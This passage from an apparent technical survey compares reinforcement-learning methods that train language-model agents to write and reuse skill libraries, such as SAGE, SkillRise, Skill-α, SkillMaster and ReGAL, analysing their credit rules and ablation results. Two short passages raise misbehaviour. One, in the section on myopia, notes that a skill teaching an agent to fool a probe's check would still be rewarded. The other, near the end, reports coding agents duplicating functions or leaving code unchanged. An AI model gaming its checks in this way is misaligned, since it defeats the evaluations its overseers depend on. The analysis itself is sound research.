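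The outcome-only agent is close to a direct test of per-task scoring, because its library carries over from one task to the next but each task earns only its own score. Adding the reuse bonus raised the completion rate by 5.3 points on scenarios and 2.2 points on single tasks. The agent also wrote more functions and used more of them. These results fit the argument that per-task scoring under-rewards tool making.

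The effect is small, though. The test set has 56 scenarios and 168 tasks, so 5.3 points is three scenarios and 2.2 points is about four tasks. Each figure is an average over three evaluation runs of one trained model, so the reported spread of about 1.5 points covers variation between evaluation runs but not between training runs. A second training run with the same reward might differ by three scenarios through chance alone.

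The outcome-only agent also had other reasons to write functions. It was prompted to define a new function when none in the library fits, to make functions "abstract, modular, and reusable", and to use arguments instead of fixed values. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 1,129 attempts by Claude in which at least the first two tasks of the scenario had succeeded. They also saved the model every five steps and kept the version with the best combined score on 60 development tasks from 20 scenarios. Because that score included completing whole scenarios, it may have favoured versions that made tools, though 20 scenarios are too few for a precise choice.

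These influences probably make the gap smaller than it would be under pure per-task scoring. They also explain why the outcome-only agent kept writing functions. The experiment can't show whether an agent would learn to invest without being told to.

### Why a bonus for joint success lowered skill use

The agent trained with a bonus for completing both tasks used skills less than the outcome-only agent did, and it took nearly as many steps as the agent without a library. This bonus seems fairer than one for reuse, since the agent can't earn it by calling a useless function. But Wang, Yan and colleagues suspect that early in training, when many pairs succeeded without any reuse, the bonus reinforced solving tasks without skills.

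That can't be the whole explanation under GRPO, which compares each attempt with others in its group. If attempts with and without skills succeeded equally often, the bonus would favour neither on average. Attempts without skills must also have succeeded more often, at least for a while.

The way the bonus is calculated makes this likely for any function that takes effort to write. In the same example, an agent that doesn't write the function has an expected reward of 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.96 on the first task, including the bonus. An agent that writes it expects 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.63 ≈ 0.90. The loss is about 0.06, compared with 0.05 under the outcome reward, because failing the first task also forfeits the bonus. The function would have to raise the second task's chance of success by about 15 percentage points before writing it increased the expected reward. Simply adding the two scores would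 have reduced the loss to 0.02.

Before reinforcement learning, skills also had almost no effect on success. The fine-tuned model completed 55.2% of single tasks with its library and 54.8% without it, so there was little benefit for a joint bonus to reward.

### Emptying the library

The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) notes that when a system is trained on task scores both to solve tasks and to develop skills, an improvement may come from better skills or from a more capable model. The SAGE experiments separated these effects by testing the same models with an empty library.

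| Model | Library | Single tasks (%) | All three (%) | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | kept | 55.2 | 41.7 | 11.4 | 1,340 |
| After fine-tuning | emptied | 54.8 | 39.9 | 13.5 | 1,611 |
| After SAGE | kept | 72.0 | 60.7 | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| After SAGE | emptied | 71.4 | 54.8 | 16.0 | 1,937 |

Reinforcement learning raised the library's contribution to scenario completion from 1.8 points to 5.9. SAGE outperforms GRPO without a library by 8.9 points, and about two-thirds of that lead disappears when SAGE's library is empty. The remaining 3 points come from the model's weights.

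On single tasks, however, the library adds only 0.6 points, or one more task out of 168. The two results are compatible because a scenario counts only if all three of its tasks succeed. Tasks that share functions tend to succeed or fail together, so nearly the same number of successes can complete more scenarios. The library also saves about four steps and 460 tokens per task. Voyager's library likewise mostly shortened work that the agent could already do.

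The paper's reported savings of 26% in steps and 59% in tokens are harder to attribute to the library, because they compare SAGE with GRPO applied to the original model. When GRPO without a library started from the same fine-tuned model as SAGE, it used 12.8 steps and 1,284 tokens, fewer tokens than SAGE. Most of the savings therefore seem to come from imitating Claude's concise attempts. SAGE still had a higher success rate than this baseline.

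### Near-identical tasks

All of these results depend on how alike the tasks in a scenario are. Some tasks have identical wording and differ only in the user. By default, the agent's harness also receives the name of each task's scenario, so the agent gets only functions from tasks in that scenario.

Wang, Yan and colleagues tried removing this help. Searching for earlier tasks with overlapping wording worked just as well, because tasks in a scenario share wording, and the agent completed 72.0% of single tasks and 60.1% of scenarios. Searching the functions themselves, as an agent with a large mixed library would have to, lowered these rates to 66.3% and 56.0%. GRPO without any library completed more single tasks, at 69.2%.

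SAGE completed 50.1% of single tasks on AppWorld's harder test set, compared with 40.7% for GRPO without a library. This set involves Amazon and Gmail, two apps the agent never used in training. The tasks still came in groups of three, so the result shows that the habit of writing functions carries over to new apps, but not that a function helps with a different kind of task.

### A longer chain did worse

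SAGE did worse when trained on whole three-task scenarios instead of pairs of tasks, although the longer chain ought to reward reuse more because a function has two chances to be useful. The share of completed scenarios fell from 60.7% to 54.8%, single-task success fell from 72.0% to 70.6%, and token use rose from 1,475 to 2,585. The three-task agent's results also varied more between evaluation runs, by 4.2 points for whole scenarios.

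Wang, Yan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the tasks are so similar that the agent writes most of the useful functions during the first one, so it earns most of its credit for writing skills on that task and most of its credit for using them on later ones. Second, GRPO assumes that all eight attempts in a group start from the same position, but by the third task each has its own library, so an attempt may do well because it inherited a good function and not because of anything it did.

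Their formula for longer chains is also a poor test of a longer horizon, because a task earns at most one bonus for writing functions, however many later tasks use them. A third task therefore can't make it worthwhile to write a tool that needs two uses to justify the effort. In a three-task chain, the middle task can earn bonuses for both writing and using functions, for a maximum reward of 3.

### Skill1: one result, three kinds of credit

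Arranging tasks in chains takes extra work, and developers may not know which tasks are related. *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses single tasks and a library of up to 5,000 skills that persists throughout training. For each task, the agent, a model with 7 billion parameters, writes a search query, and a fixed embedding model returns the closest skills. The agent ranks them and attempts the task with the text of the top-ranked skill in its context window. It then writes a new skill, which the harness stores only if the attempt succeeded.

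Each task yields one reward r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The method derives three kinds of credit from it:

- For using a skill, the agent receives r.
- For choosing a skill, it receives more credit the closer its ranking comes to the order of the skills' utility scores. A skill's utility U is a running average of the results on tasks for which the search returned it.
- For writing a skill, it receives r − Û, where Û is the highest utility among the skills the search returned.

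If the library already has a skill with a utility of 0.9, writing a new one earns 0.1 on success and −0.9 on failure. If the best available skill has a utility of 0.3, success earns 0.7. The reward is meant to encourage new skills where the library is weak and discourage duplicates. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it is a substitute for the ideal signal, the new skill's effect on future tasks, which isn't available when the reward is needed for training.

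The substitute has a serious gap because it can't teach the model to write better skills. The agent writes a skill after the attempt has ended, when r and Û are already fixed, so a careful skill and a useless one written after the same attempt would earn the same credit. Only the utility scores favor good skills. They influence the choice among existing skills and which ones the harness deletes when the library is full.

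The credit for writing still seems to help. Setting it to zero lowered success on ALFWorld's household tasks from 97.5% to 94.9%, and removing the credit for choosing as well lowered it to 90.2%. Without a library, the agent reached 80.9%. This 16.6-point drop from 97.5% overstates the library's value, because GiGPO, the strongest method without skills, reached 90.8% in earlier work with the same starting model. On Webshop, the agent with the skill library reached 82.9%, ten points ahead of GiGPO. Each training step took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as with GRPO, and the library was full by step 100.

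### SkillRise: credit for the notes alone

*SkillRise* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also uses chains of tasks, but separates solving tasks from writing skills. It groups tasks from the same family and orders them from easy to hard. In Webshop, a family is a product category, and a task is harder if the customer specifies more attributes and options. The agent does three tasks in a row, starting with an empty skill document. After each of the first two, it rewrites the whole document, and only the document passes to the next task.

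Under the rewriting prompt, the agent should replace details such as "drawer 3" with general terms such as "a receptacle". If the attempt failed, the agent should record what went wrong, and if it learned little from the attempt, it should leave the document almost unchanged.

An attempt at task i earns only its own result rᵢ. The rewrite that follows it earns the results of the later tasks in the chain, with a cross-episode discount γ of 0.6:

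credit for the rewrite after task i = γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + …

Suppose the agent fails the first task and succeeds at the other two, so its attempts earn 0, 1 and 1. The rewrite of its notes after the first task earns 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96 despite the failure, because the notes may have helped with the later tasks. The rewrite after the second task earns 0.6. GRPO compares each rewrite only with the other rewrites at the same point in the chain, across eight separate runs.

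This reward depends on what the agent writes, unlike Skill1's credit for writing. Two different documents written after the same attempt can lead to different results on the next task, and training favours the one that leads to the better result. The reward is for later success, whether or not the agent refers to the document, so using a useless note adds nothing to it.

Separating the phases also removes the central trade-off in per-task scoring. Writing uses none of the task's turns and can't lower its score, so there is no immediate loss for later rewards to outweigh. This probably explains why the discount hardly mattered. Lu and colleagues tried four values from 0.3 to 0.7, and the final results were within about one percentage point of one another. In the earlier example, where writing a tool reduced the reward by 0.05, the discount determined whether training encouraged it. With separate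 phases, however, the agent never learns when to write, because the harness prompts a rewrite after every task but the last.

The table shows first-attempt success on 128 held-out tasks from each benchmark. All four methods trained the same 4-billion-parameter model. ScienceWorld is a set of simulated science experiments.

| Method | ALFWorld (%) | Webshop (%) | ScienceWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
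| GRPO | 79.7 | 75.8 | 42.2 |
| GiGPO | 83.6 | 77.3 | 46.1 |
| LaMer | 76.7 | 74.2 | 41.4 |
| SkillRise | 85.9 | 84.4 | 54.6 |

The leads over GiGPO are 3, 9 and 11 tasks. Lu and colleagues think they come largely from the model's weights, which absorb shared routines faster when training groups related tasks together. Results from a version that kept the chains but dropped the document partly support this. It finished training on ALFWorld roughly three points behind the full system, while GRPO finished more than six points behind, so about half the gain over GRPO didn't need the document.

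The document's own effect shows more clearly when the chains get longer at test time. SkillRise completed 83.6% of the ALFWorld test tasks when they were arranged in chains of two, and 87.5% in chains of six, which are twice as long as the chains used in training. The difference is five tasks out of 128, each attempted once. The rise is modest, but it is what a useful library should produce, and the other methods showed no steady improvement.

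Practice on different tasks also taught the agent to write notes that helped when it retried the same task. Within three attempts, it solved 96.1% of Webshop tasks, compared with 94.5% for LaMer, which trains on repeated attempts. On ScienceWorld, it solved 61.0% and LaMer solved 46.8%. Skills for a family of tasks may therefore help both with other tasks in the family and with retries of the same task, though Lu and colleagues tested only small models on text-based benchmarks. Their method also needs someone to label the families in advance.

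Skill1 scored 97.5% on ALFWorld and SkillRise scored 85.9%, but the scores aren't enough to tell which credit rule is better. The two systems started from different models, and GiGPO scored 90.8% in one comparison and 83.6% in the other.

### ReSkill: comparing versions within a group

SAGE rewards any skill that a successful task uses, and SkillRise rewards the notes that precede success, but neither checks how the same task would have gone without the skill or notes. *RESKILL* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds that check into GRPO's groups of attempts. After a revision to the skill library, some attempts in a group use the new version and the rest use the old one, so any systematic difference in success must come from the revision.

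The method estimates each version's success rate from its results, giving older results less weight because the model has changed since. It uses Thompson sampling to assign more attempts to the version that is doing better, but always assigns some to the other. After five training steps, it adopts the version with the higher estimate and starts testing a new revision.

Suppose the old version succeeds in two of four attempts and the new one in three of four. Starting from a neutral estimate, the method puts their success rates at 50% and 67% and accepts the revision. But the chance that the new version is really better is only about 74%, so a reliable trial needs many more attempts. Because the rule compares averages without requiring a minimum margin, it will accept some useless revisions.

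Averaged over three replicates, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 89.8% of ALFWorld tasks. The same model reached 75.3% with GRPO and 83.9% with SkillRL, which also trains with a skill library but doesn't test its revisions in this way. On household layouts absent from training, the model completed 89.6% of tasks with this method, 75.9% with GRPO and 82.1% with SkillRL.

However, Claude 4.5 Sonnet revises the skills, not the trained agent. It proposes revisions after reading the agent's failures, and they are kept or discarded based on the results. The agent learns to work with a changing library, but it isn't rewarded for building one.

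## Testing a new tool on other tasks at once

In a task chain, the agent is rewarded for a skill only when it reaches a later task that can use it. A trainer can give the reward sooner by testing each new skill as soon as the agent has written it. The trainer runs a few other tasks with and without the skill and rewards the agent for the difference in results. These *probe tasks* stand in for the future tasks in the definition of a tool's worth, so the accuracy of the reward depends on how well the trainer guesses what the later tasks will be like.

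### What a few probe runs can show

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of Spotify tasks without a login function and on 63% with it. The trainer picks four probe tasks and runs each once with the function and once without. The expected difference in success rate is 0.03, but a single test can only give a multiple of 0.25. The function appears to help in 39% of such tests, make no difference in 28%, and do harm in 33%. A much better function, which raises success to 90%, appears helpful in 73% of tests and harmful in 6%. To separate 63% from 60% by two standard errors, the trainer would need about 2,100 runs with the first function and as many without it.

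Training can cope with this noise because useful functions receive higher rewards on average over thousands of tests, which shifts the model toward writing them. Deciding whether to keep a particular function is harder because the only evidence is its four probes.

A probe also measures the gain per use but not the number of uses. In the earlier example, a probe reward of 0.03 would not make up for the 0.05 that the agent lost by writing the function, so the trainer would have to multiply the gain by the expected number of later uses. Like SkillRise, the three methods below avoid this problem by having the model write its tools outside the tasks it is solving, and don't teach it when to write one.

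### Skill-α: the old version against the new

In *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Piao and colleagues (2026) train Skill-α, a model that only edits skills, from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Skill-α reads the current skill, a text file of instructions, and some new evidence, such as part of a document or records of four past attempts. It then adds sections, rewrites one, merges several, deletes one, or changes nothing. Training does not change GPT-4o, the separate model that uses the skill to do the tasks.

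At each training step, the editor proposes eight candidate edits to the same skill. GPT-4o attempts one probe task, which the editor has no access to, with the old skill and then with each edited version. Shen and colleagues' *rollback reward* is 1 if the edited version scores higher than the old one and 0 otherwise. A candidate that changes nothing earns 1 if no other candidate beats the old version.

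On a probe that GPT-4o either passes or fails, an edit earns its reward only if the old version fails and the new one passes. If the old version passes with probability β₀ and the new one with probability β, the expected reward is

(1 − β₀) · β

With a baseline of 60%, the expected rewards are:

| Candidate | Success rate with it | True gain | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very useful edit | 90% | +0.30 | 0.36 |
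| Slightly useful edit | 63% | +0.03 | 0.25 |
| Useless edit | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Harmful edit | 30% | −0.30 | 0.12 |
| No change | 60% | 0 | at least 0.60 |

The reward ranks the edits correctly, but even a harmful edit earns something, and changing nothing earns more than the 0.40 that a perfect edit would. The probes therefore have to be tasks that the old skill usually fails. At a baseline of 10%, an edit that raises success to 40% earns 0.36, while changing nothing earns about 0.13 if the other seven candidates are equally good. On two of the three training benchmarks, Shen and colleagues drew the probes from tasks that GPT-4o had failed or only partly completed. This seems to have worked, because in the final training run added sections earned a reward 21% of the time, compared with 9% for changing nothing.

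Individual rewards can still be due to luck, because each one compares a single run with the old skill to a single run with the new one. One edit to a skill for phone support added a section on international roaming, and GPT-4o then passed a probe that it had failed with the old skill. GPT-4o also went from failing to passing after another edit, which recommended simple language and more reassurance for anxious customers. The second edit in particular may not have caused the change.

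Subtracting the old skill's score from every reward would not affect training, because all eight candidates share the same run of the old skill and GRPO compares each candidate with the group's average. The rollback rule matters because it also scores the option of leaving the skill unchanged. It gives every edit 0 when the old skill passes, so the model learns about edits only from probes that the old skill failed.

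In an ablation, Shen and colleagues rewarded each edited version by its own score instead. The success rate on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, fell from 55.8% to 46.7%, and the editor mostly chose to change nothing. When they removed the option to change nothing under both rewards, the gap on the 100-task test set shrank from 9.2 points to 5.0.

With skills from Skill-α, GPT-4o completed an average of 56.7% of the tau2-bench tasks over three training runs with different probes, with a standard deviation of 0.8. It completed 33.3% without any skill and 49.2% with the best competing method. On spreadsheet tasks, Skill-α averaged 26.7%, hardly more than the 26.2% for skills written with a prompt that Anthropic publishes. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark not used in training, its skills raised GPT-4o's average from 56.1% to 57.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 58.9%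 to 62.9%. The other methods' skills all lowered both averages.

### SkillMaster: one model that acts and edits

*SkillMaster* (Yang, Piao and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model with 7 billion parameters to solve tasks and maintain its own skill library. After each attempt, the model reads the record and adds a skill, revises one, or leaves the library unchanged. If it makes a change, the trainer runs the same four probe tasks with the old library and with the new one. The probes come from the same type of household task in ALFWorld and from the same product category in Webshop.

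A failed probe scores 0. A successful one scores 1 plus the fraction of the step limit left unused, so a skill can earn a reward by making the agent faster as well as more successful. If δ̄ is the average change in score, w the number of probes that improved and l the number that got worse, the reward for the change is

δ̄ + 0.3 · (w − l)/4

In one case, a skill's instructions were to put food in the microwave and then heat it, but the simulator heats only what the agent is holding. The agent corrected the instructions, and on a probe task the heating took two steps instead of eight. With a limit of 50 steps, this adds 0.12 to the probe's score. If a second probe gains the same, a third loses 0.04 and the fourth doesn't change, then δ̄ is 0.05 and the second term is 0.075, for a reward of 0.125. More than half of the reward comes from the second term, which counts wins and losses and so gives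 saving one step the same weight as turning a failure into a success.

The trainer saves a change only if this reward is positive. A useless change still shifts the number of steps at random, so it has nearly an even chance of entering the library unless many probes tie. During training on ALFWorld, the library grew from 58 skills to 118. After training, the harness runs no probes and saves every valid change.

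Yang and colleagues also keep the rewards for acting and editing separate. Suppose one attempt solves its task and then writes a harmful skill, with rewards of 1 and −0.2, while another fails its task and then writes a useful skill, with rewards of 0 and 0.2. The summed rewards would be 0.8 for the first attempt and 0.2 for the second, so training would reinforce the harmful skill. Their method instead computes two advantages in each group of eight, one from task results and one from editing rewards, and applies each only to the text the model wrote in that phase. But the model then gets no credit for trying something during a task that would help it write a better skill afterwards.

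The table shows success rates in percent.

| Training | ALFWorld | Webshop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GRPO, with a review after each attempt but no edits | 78.4 | 66.9 |
| SkillRL, with a teacher model writing the skills | 89.9 | 72.7 |
| GRPO after fine-tuning, with a fixed library | 92.2 | 75.8 |
| SkillMaster | 98.7 | 82.0 |

The fourth row is the fairest comparison with SkillMaster, because that model started with the same initial library and the same fine-tuning on examples by Claude. Fine-tuning and the fixed library account for 14.6 of the 21.1 points that SkillMaster gains over plain GRPO on ALFWorld. Learning to edit adds the other 6.5.

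The skills the agent wrote during training don't seem to explain those 6.5 points. When Yang and colleagues restored the original library before testing, success fell by only 0.3 points on ALFWorld and rose by 2.7 on Webshop. The agent could still write new skills during these tests. To measure how much this helped, they emptied the library of one trained Webshop model. The model completed 65.6% of tasks when it could not save anything and 71.9% when it could. With the original library, it completed 85.2%. The agent had therefore learned to write skills that helped with later tasks, but the skills it started with helped more.

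It also edited the library less often as training went on, after about 19% of attempts early in the ALFWorld run and 2% at the end. Yang and colleagues see this as consolidation of a mature library. The probes may also be part of the reason, since an agent that already succeeds almost every time can gain little by improving its skills.

### SMITH: tools tested on harder questions

SMITH, the method in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, also uses probes to reward tools in its build tasks. After the 4-billion-parameter model writes a function from four easy solved examples, the trainer tests the function on 16 hard hidden questions of the same type. The paper's grading instructions describe a neat, well-named function that solves only quadratic equations, while the questions include a fifth-degree one. That function would earn little reward, although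 it might fit every example the model saw.

A copy of the model, updated every five training steps, answers the hidden questions after seeing only the function's formal description. An answer counts only if it came from a successful call to the function. The main reward is the share of correct answers, with a smaller reward for a description that matches the code. A judge model also rates the tool's quality.

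The trainer never runs the questions without the tool. This doesn't matter for comparing tools, since all eight attempts at a build task would have the same baseline.

SMITH was trained on 13 types of question from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles and calculations. On ten other types, for which it had to write new tools, it averaged 79.8%. The same model without this training reached 58.3% with LATM's method and 76.5% with CRAFT, and a 30-billion-parameter model using LATM's method reached 74.1%. The lead over CRAFT is small, given that repeated evaluations of SMITH varied by about two points. But SMITH wrote an average of 100 tokens per question, compared with 418 for CRAFT and 3,206 for the original model reasoning without tools.

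SMITH's tools also helped a 350-million-parameter model that had played no part in the training. On questions of unseen types, this model answered 11.6% correctly on its own, 23.4% with tools from the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, 41.5% with tools from the 30-billion-parameter model, and 42.9% with SMITH's tools.

### When the probes mislead

The probes may not resemble the tasks that come later. SkillMaster needs related tasks as probes, and Yang and colleagues report that random ones consistently gave worse results. Related tasks are easy to find in ALFWorld and Webshop because their tasks come in categories, but a personal assistant's work does not. For a benchmark of search questions without such categories, Yang and colleagues chose probes by the similarity of the questions' embeddings, and SkillMaster beat SkillRL by only 0.9 points.

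Skill-α has a different bias, because it draws many of its probes from past failures. An edit that fixes one of these earns the full reward even if it breaks ten tasks that used to work. On BFCL, Skill-α's skills raised GPT-4o's average success slightly but lowered it on three of the eight groups of functions, by ten points for travel booking. The trainer could catch some of this damage by including tasks that the old skill passes and penalizing edits that make them fail.

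A model can also learn to write tools that work on the probes but on little else. Hiding the probes helps, as does using more of them. In SMITH's ablation experiments, testing each tool on one hidden question instead of 16 lowered accuracy on unseen types from 78.3% to 73.9%, although it raised accuracy on a benchmark of questions about large tables. The model that runs the probes also matters. When the 350-million-parameter model tested the tools during training, it did best with the resulting tools on the 13 training types, but on the unseen types it reached only 30.2% with them, compared with 42.9% with the normal SMITH tools.

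The other parts of the reward can go wrong as well. In an earlier version of SMITH, the share of tools that failed the basic format check rose from 2.6% to 28.6% in two training steps. The paper attributes this mainly to the judge, which favoured code split into several functions and gave half marks when the description named a function that didn't exist. Tools that passed the check still did almost as well on the hidden questions as before.

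Probes also require extra runs. SkillMaster uses eight for each change, which averaged about 1.5 per attempt at the start of the ALFWorld run and 0.2 at the end, and training took 32% longer than without them. Skill-α needed roughly 16,000 GPT-4o runs for its rewards, in addition to 443 hours of GPU time. Once trained, it needs no probes and writes a skill in under two minutes on average, while the other methods took between four and 52 minutes. For agents whose tasks last hours, the probe runs would take far longer.

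The hardest case is a tool that is useful only in combination with others. Suppose one function converts bank statements into a standard format and another finds duplicate payments in that format. Neither helps alone, but together they raise success from 60% to 80%. If the agent writes the converter first, the probes show no gain and the agent gets no reward. If the converter stays in the library anyway, the second function gets the whole reward of 0.20. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to write the converter. Each of SMITH's build tasks calls for one function, and its developers never saw the model write several at once. Skill-α scores each edit separately, and Shen and colleagues suggest rewards over a longer horizon as future work. The trainer could wait until both functions exist before running the probes, but would then have to divide the credit between them, as in a task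 chain.

### Is the agent still myopic?

Arguably, an agent trained this way is myopic, because its reward ends with the probe runs and it gets no feedback from real later tasks. An edit that clutters the library for months doesn't lower its reward if the four probes go well. The foresight comes from the trainer's choice of probes, much as it comes from the overseer's approval in MONA. If the trainer chose different probes, the same model would learn to write different skills, regardless of what its users needed.

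The other answer is that the agent has to look ahead to earn the reward, because it can't see the probes and must work out from one task what would help with others. If the probes are a fair sample of future tasks, their average result equals the expected gain per later use. Training then favours the same tools that credit from those future tasks would favour, except that the probes don't measure how often each tool is needed. SkillMaster's training isn't myopic by the earlier definition, since the credit for an edit comes from other tasks that run afterwards.

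Both answers describe the training correctly, but they lead to different expectations about how the agent will behave when its future work differs from the probes. To test this, a developer could train an agent on Spotify probes, then tell it at the end of a Spotify task that all its remaining work will be in Gmail. An agent that uses forecasts would save something that helps with Gmail, or nothing, while one that has only learned what the probes reward would save another Spotify skill.

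The short horizon also doesn't protect against reward hacking the way MONA does, because a probe reward depends on results, as a reward for reuse does. If a skill showed the agent how to fool the check on a probe task, the skill's author would still earn the reward.

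## Refactoring solved tasks into a library offline

Chains of tasks and probe runs both reward an agent for preparing for tasks it hasn't met. A developer can also leave the agent unchanged. The agent solves each task separately, with whatever one-off code works, and another process later rewrites the finished solutions to share functions. Programmers call this *refactoring*, or improving the structure of working code without changing what it does.

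The agent then doesn't need to think about later tasks, because another process builds the library. That process also has an easier job than the agent would. If twelve solutions contain the same login steps, it can count the repetition instead of forecasting it. Replacing the twelve copies with one shared function also benefits the refactoring job itself, so even per-task scoring rewards writing the function.

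### Description length

A refactoring process needs a way to tell whether a new function improves the library. Most methods use *description length*, the size of the library plus the size of all the programs written with it. If the login steps take 30 tokens to write out in full, and a shared function takes 50 tokens to define and 10 to call, the function reduces the description length once it is used at least three times.

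| Solutions that log in | Tokens without the function | Tokens with the function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 |
| 3 | 90 | 80 |
| 4 | 120 | 90 |

The function shortens the total code from its third use onward, since the break-even formula gives 50/(30 − 10) = 2.5. Here the formula counts only the length of the finished code, not the effort of writing it. *ReLay* (2026), which builds a function library from programs for analog chip layouts, also adds two tokens for each program that imports a function. Even then, three uses take 86 tokens with the function and 90 without it. The system accepts a function only if at least three programs from three independent design groups use it, which keeps out functions that reflect only one group's habits.

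*Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony* (2026) measures how much sharing a library saves. Written with only the basic rules of a grammar, the descriptions of a set of pieces had a total size of 87. A library shared by all the pieces cut the descriptions to 27 and took up 31 itself, for a total of 58. When each piece had its own library, the descriptions were almost as short, at 28, but the libraries took up 47, for a total of 75. Separate libraries are roughly what agents would build if each optimized only for its own task.

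### DreamCoder's waking and sleeping

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea before language models could write much code. The system solves small programming problems, such as sorting a list or drawing a figure, in cycles of one "wake" phase and two "sleep" phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve the current tasks, trying the most probable first. In the first sleep phase, called abstraction, it finds code that the solutions have in common and adds it to its library as new functions. In the second, called dreaming, it trains a neural network on past solutions and random programs built from the library, so that the network can guide the next search.

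Two early tasks are to double every number in a list and to subtract one from every number. The system's first solutions are clumsy, and their common part is hard to see because each program mixes the steps for going through the list with the arithmetic. The system therefore considers about 10¹⁴ other ways to write the same programs, which it stores in a compact form that takes minutes to compute. One rewriting separates the two parts and exposes `map`, a standard function that applies any operation to each item of a list. Both solutions become shorter, and the system can then use `map` in harder tasks.

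Shorter programs are easier to find. Ellis and colleagues note that the difficulty of a search is roughly the number of likely functions at each step raised to the power of the program's length. With 16 functions and a ten-step program, that is about 1.1 trillion possibilities. Adding a function that shortens the program to six steps reduces this to 17⁶, or about 24 million. Adding a useless function leaves the program at ten steps and nearly doubles the number of possibilities, to about 2 trillion. This is a second reason, besides storage, to penalize every function in the library.

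The learned library for lists grew to around 20 functions. With it, the system took under ten minutes to find a sorting program that uses five function calls, compared with 32 for the same program in the starting language. Given ten minutes for each of 108 text-editing problems from a public competition, the system solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, although it had trained on a different, automatically generated set. Learning typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors.

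The system solved fewer new tasks without its abstraction phase, without dreaming, or when it stored whole solutions without compressing them. On drawing and on building towers from blocks, the full system solved nearly all the test tasks, while no alternative solved more than 60%.

### When compression prefers the narrower function

*Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (Wong, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) describes a weakness in this approach. Suppose the system has solved several drawing tasks, all of them polygons with sides of length 3. It could add a function that takes the number of sides and fixes the length at 3, or one that takes both the number and the length. Most programmers would choose the second. But the extra argument adds about one token to the definition and to every call, and it saves none on the drawings solved so far. With ten drawings,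 the more general function takes about 11 more tokens, so minimising description length selects the narrow one until a task needs a polygon of another size.

LAPS adds a short description to each training task, such as "large six gon". It gives a higher score to libraries whose functions correspond closely to single words, on the assumption that people have words for the concepts they reuse. For example, "gon" appears with both "large" and "small", which is evidence for a polygon function that works at any size. On the drawing tasks, LAPS solved an average of 82.0% of new problems, compared with 42.6% for DreamCoder.

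Some of that gain came from better search, since descriptions also guide the neural network. To measure the library's effect alone, Wong and colleagues removed the network and the descriptions at test time and ran a plain search with the best library from each method. The table shows the percentage of new tasks solved.

| Library | Text editing | Drawing | Questions about scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
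| DreamCoder | 27.2 | 41.4 | 53.6 |
| LAPS | 33.2 | 62.2 | 93.0 |

The descriptions in these runs came from templates, which use words more consistently than people do. When people wrote the training descriptions, the best drawing result was 58.6%, compared with 98.2% for templates and 49.6% for the best DreamCoder run. The method also needs someone to supply descriptions, though an agent's users already do this in their requests.

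### Refactoring by language model

DreamCoder works in a minimal formal language that few programmers use. In *ReGAL*, Stengel-Eskin, Prasad and Bansal (2024) used GPT-3.5 to do the refactoring instead, so they could work in Python. They too note that a one-off task gives no reason to write more than a one-off script.

Their method starts from at most 200 solved problems, groups similar ones and begins with the shortest. For each batch of solutions, GPT-3.5 writes helper functions and rewrites the programs to call them. The system runs each new program and adds the helper to the library if the result matches the original's. Otherwise, it gives GPT-3.5 the error and has it try again. At intervals, GPT-3.5 also revises helpers that work in some programs and fail in others. For example, a `draw_triangle` function with a hard-coded small size fails on medium triangles. The system deletes helpers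 that still fail too often.

A second model then solves new problems with the library. CodeLlama-13B, an open model, rose from 45.6% to 57.1% on drawing, from 42.8% to 68.9% on questions about dates, and from 18.8% to 26.9% on a text version of Minecraft crafting. The model saw ten worked examples with or without the library, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the smaller CodeLlama-7B gained nothing on drawing, and the 13B model lost about a point on word problems with tables. The models rarely called the helpers until prompted to consider first which ones might be relevant.

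Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, extended this to larger programs. Their method, Librarian, takes three related programs at a time and has OpenAI's o4-mini write eight candidate rewrites, each with its own shared functions. It runs the tests and throws out any candidate in which a program passes fewer tests than before. Of the rest, it keeps the one with the smallest value of

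−log p(L) − Σₙ log p(ρ′ₙ | L)

Here L is the library, ρ′ₙ is the rewritten version of program n, and p is the probability that a small language model assigns to the text. The first term is the length of the library, and the others are the lengths of the rewritten programs given the library. If every candidate fails the tests, the original code stays.

Kovačič and colleagues tested this on collections of 30 solutions to programming-contest problems and gave two commercial coding agents the same task. The length column shows length relative to the original code.

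| Code | Description length | Tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | about 84 |
| Librarian | 0.53 | 90.7 |
| Codex with o4-mini | 0.83 | 74.2 |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.07 | 82.5 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | 84.4 |

Each library had about ten functions, and programs called each function about five times on average, but 38% of the functions were used only once. The method compares whole rewrites, so a function that provides no benefit can enter the library alongside useful ones.

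Performance on new problems is a better test of the libraries. When Kovačič and colleagues added their sampling and ranking step to ReGAL, GPT-3.5's success rate rose from 49.3% to 69.9% on drawing and from 90.2% to 94.7% on dates. This suggests that much of ReGAL's weakness came from accepting the first rewrite that worked.

Whole software projects were much harder to refactor. The paper lists results for 12 collections of projects that coding agents tried to merge around a common library, and in every one the code grew to between 1.2 and 9.1 times its original description length. Claude Code sometimes wrote a library, imported it and then rewrote the same functions instead of calling them. Codex sometimes made no changes. Kovačič and colleagues suspect that some agents leave working code alone because their training rewarded only correctness, and the original already passed every test.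 These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

### Why the shortest code isn't always the best

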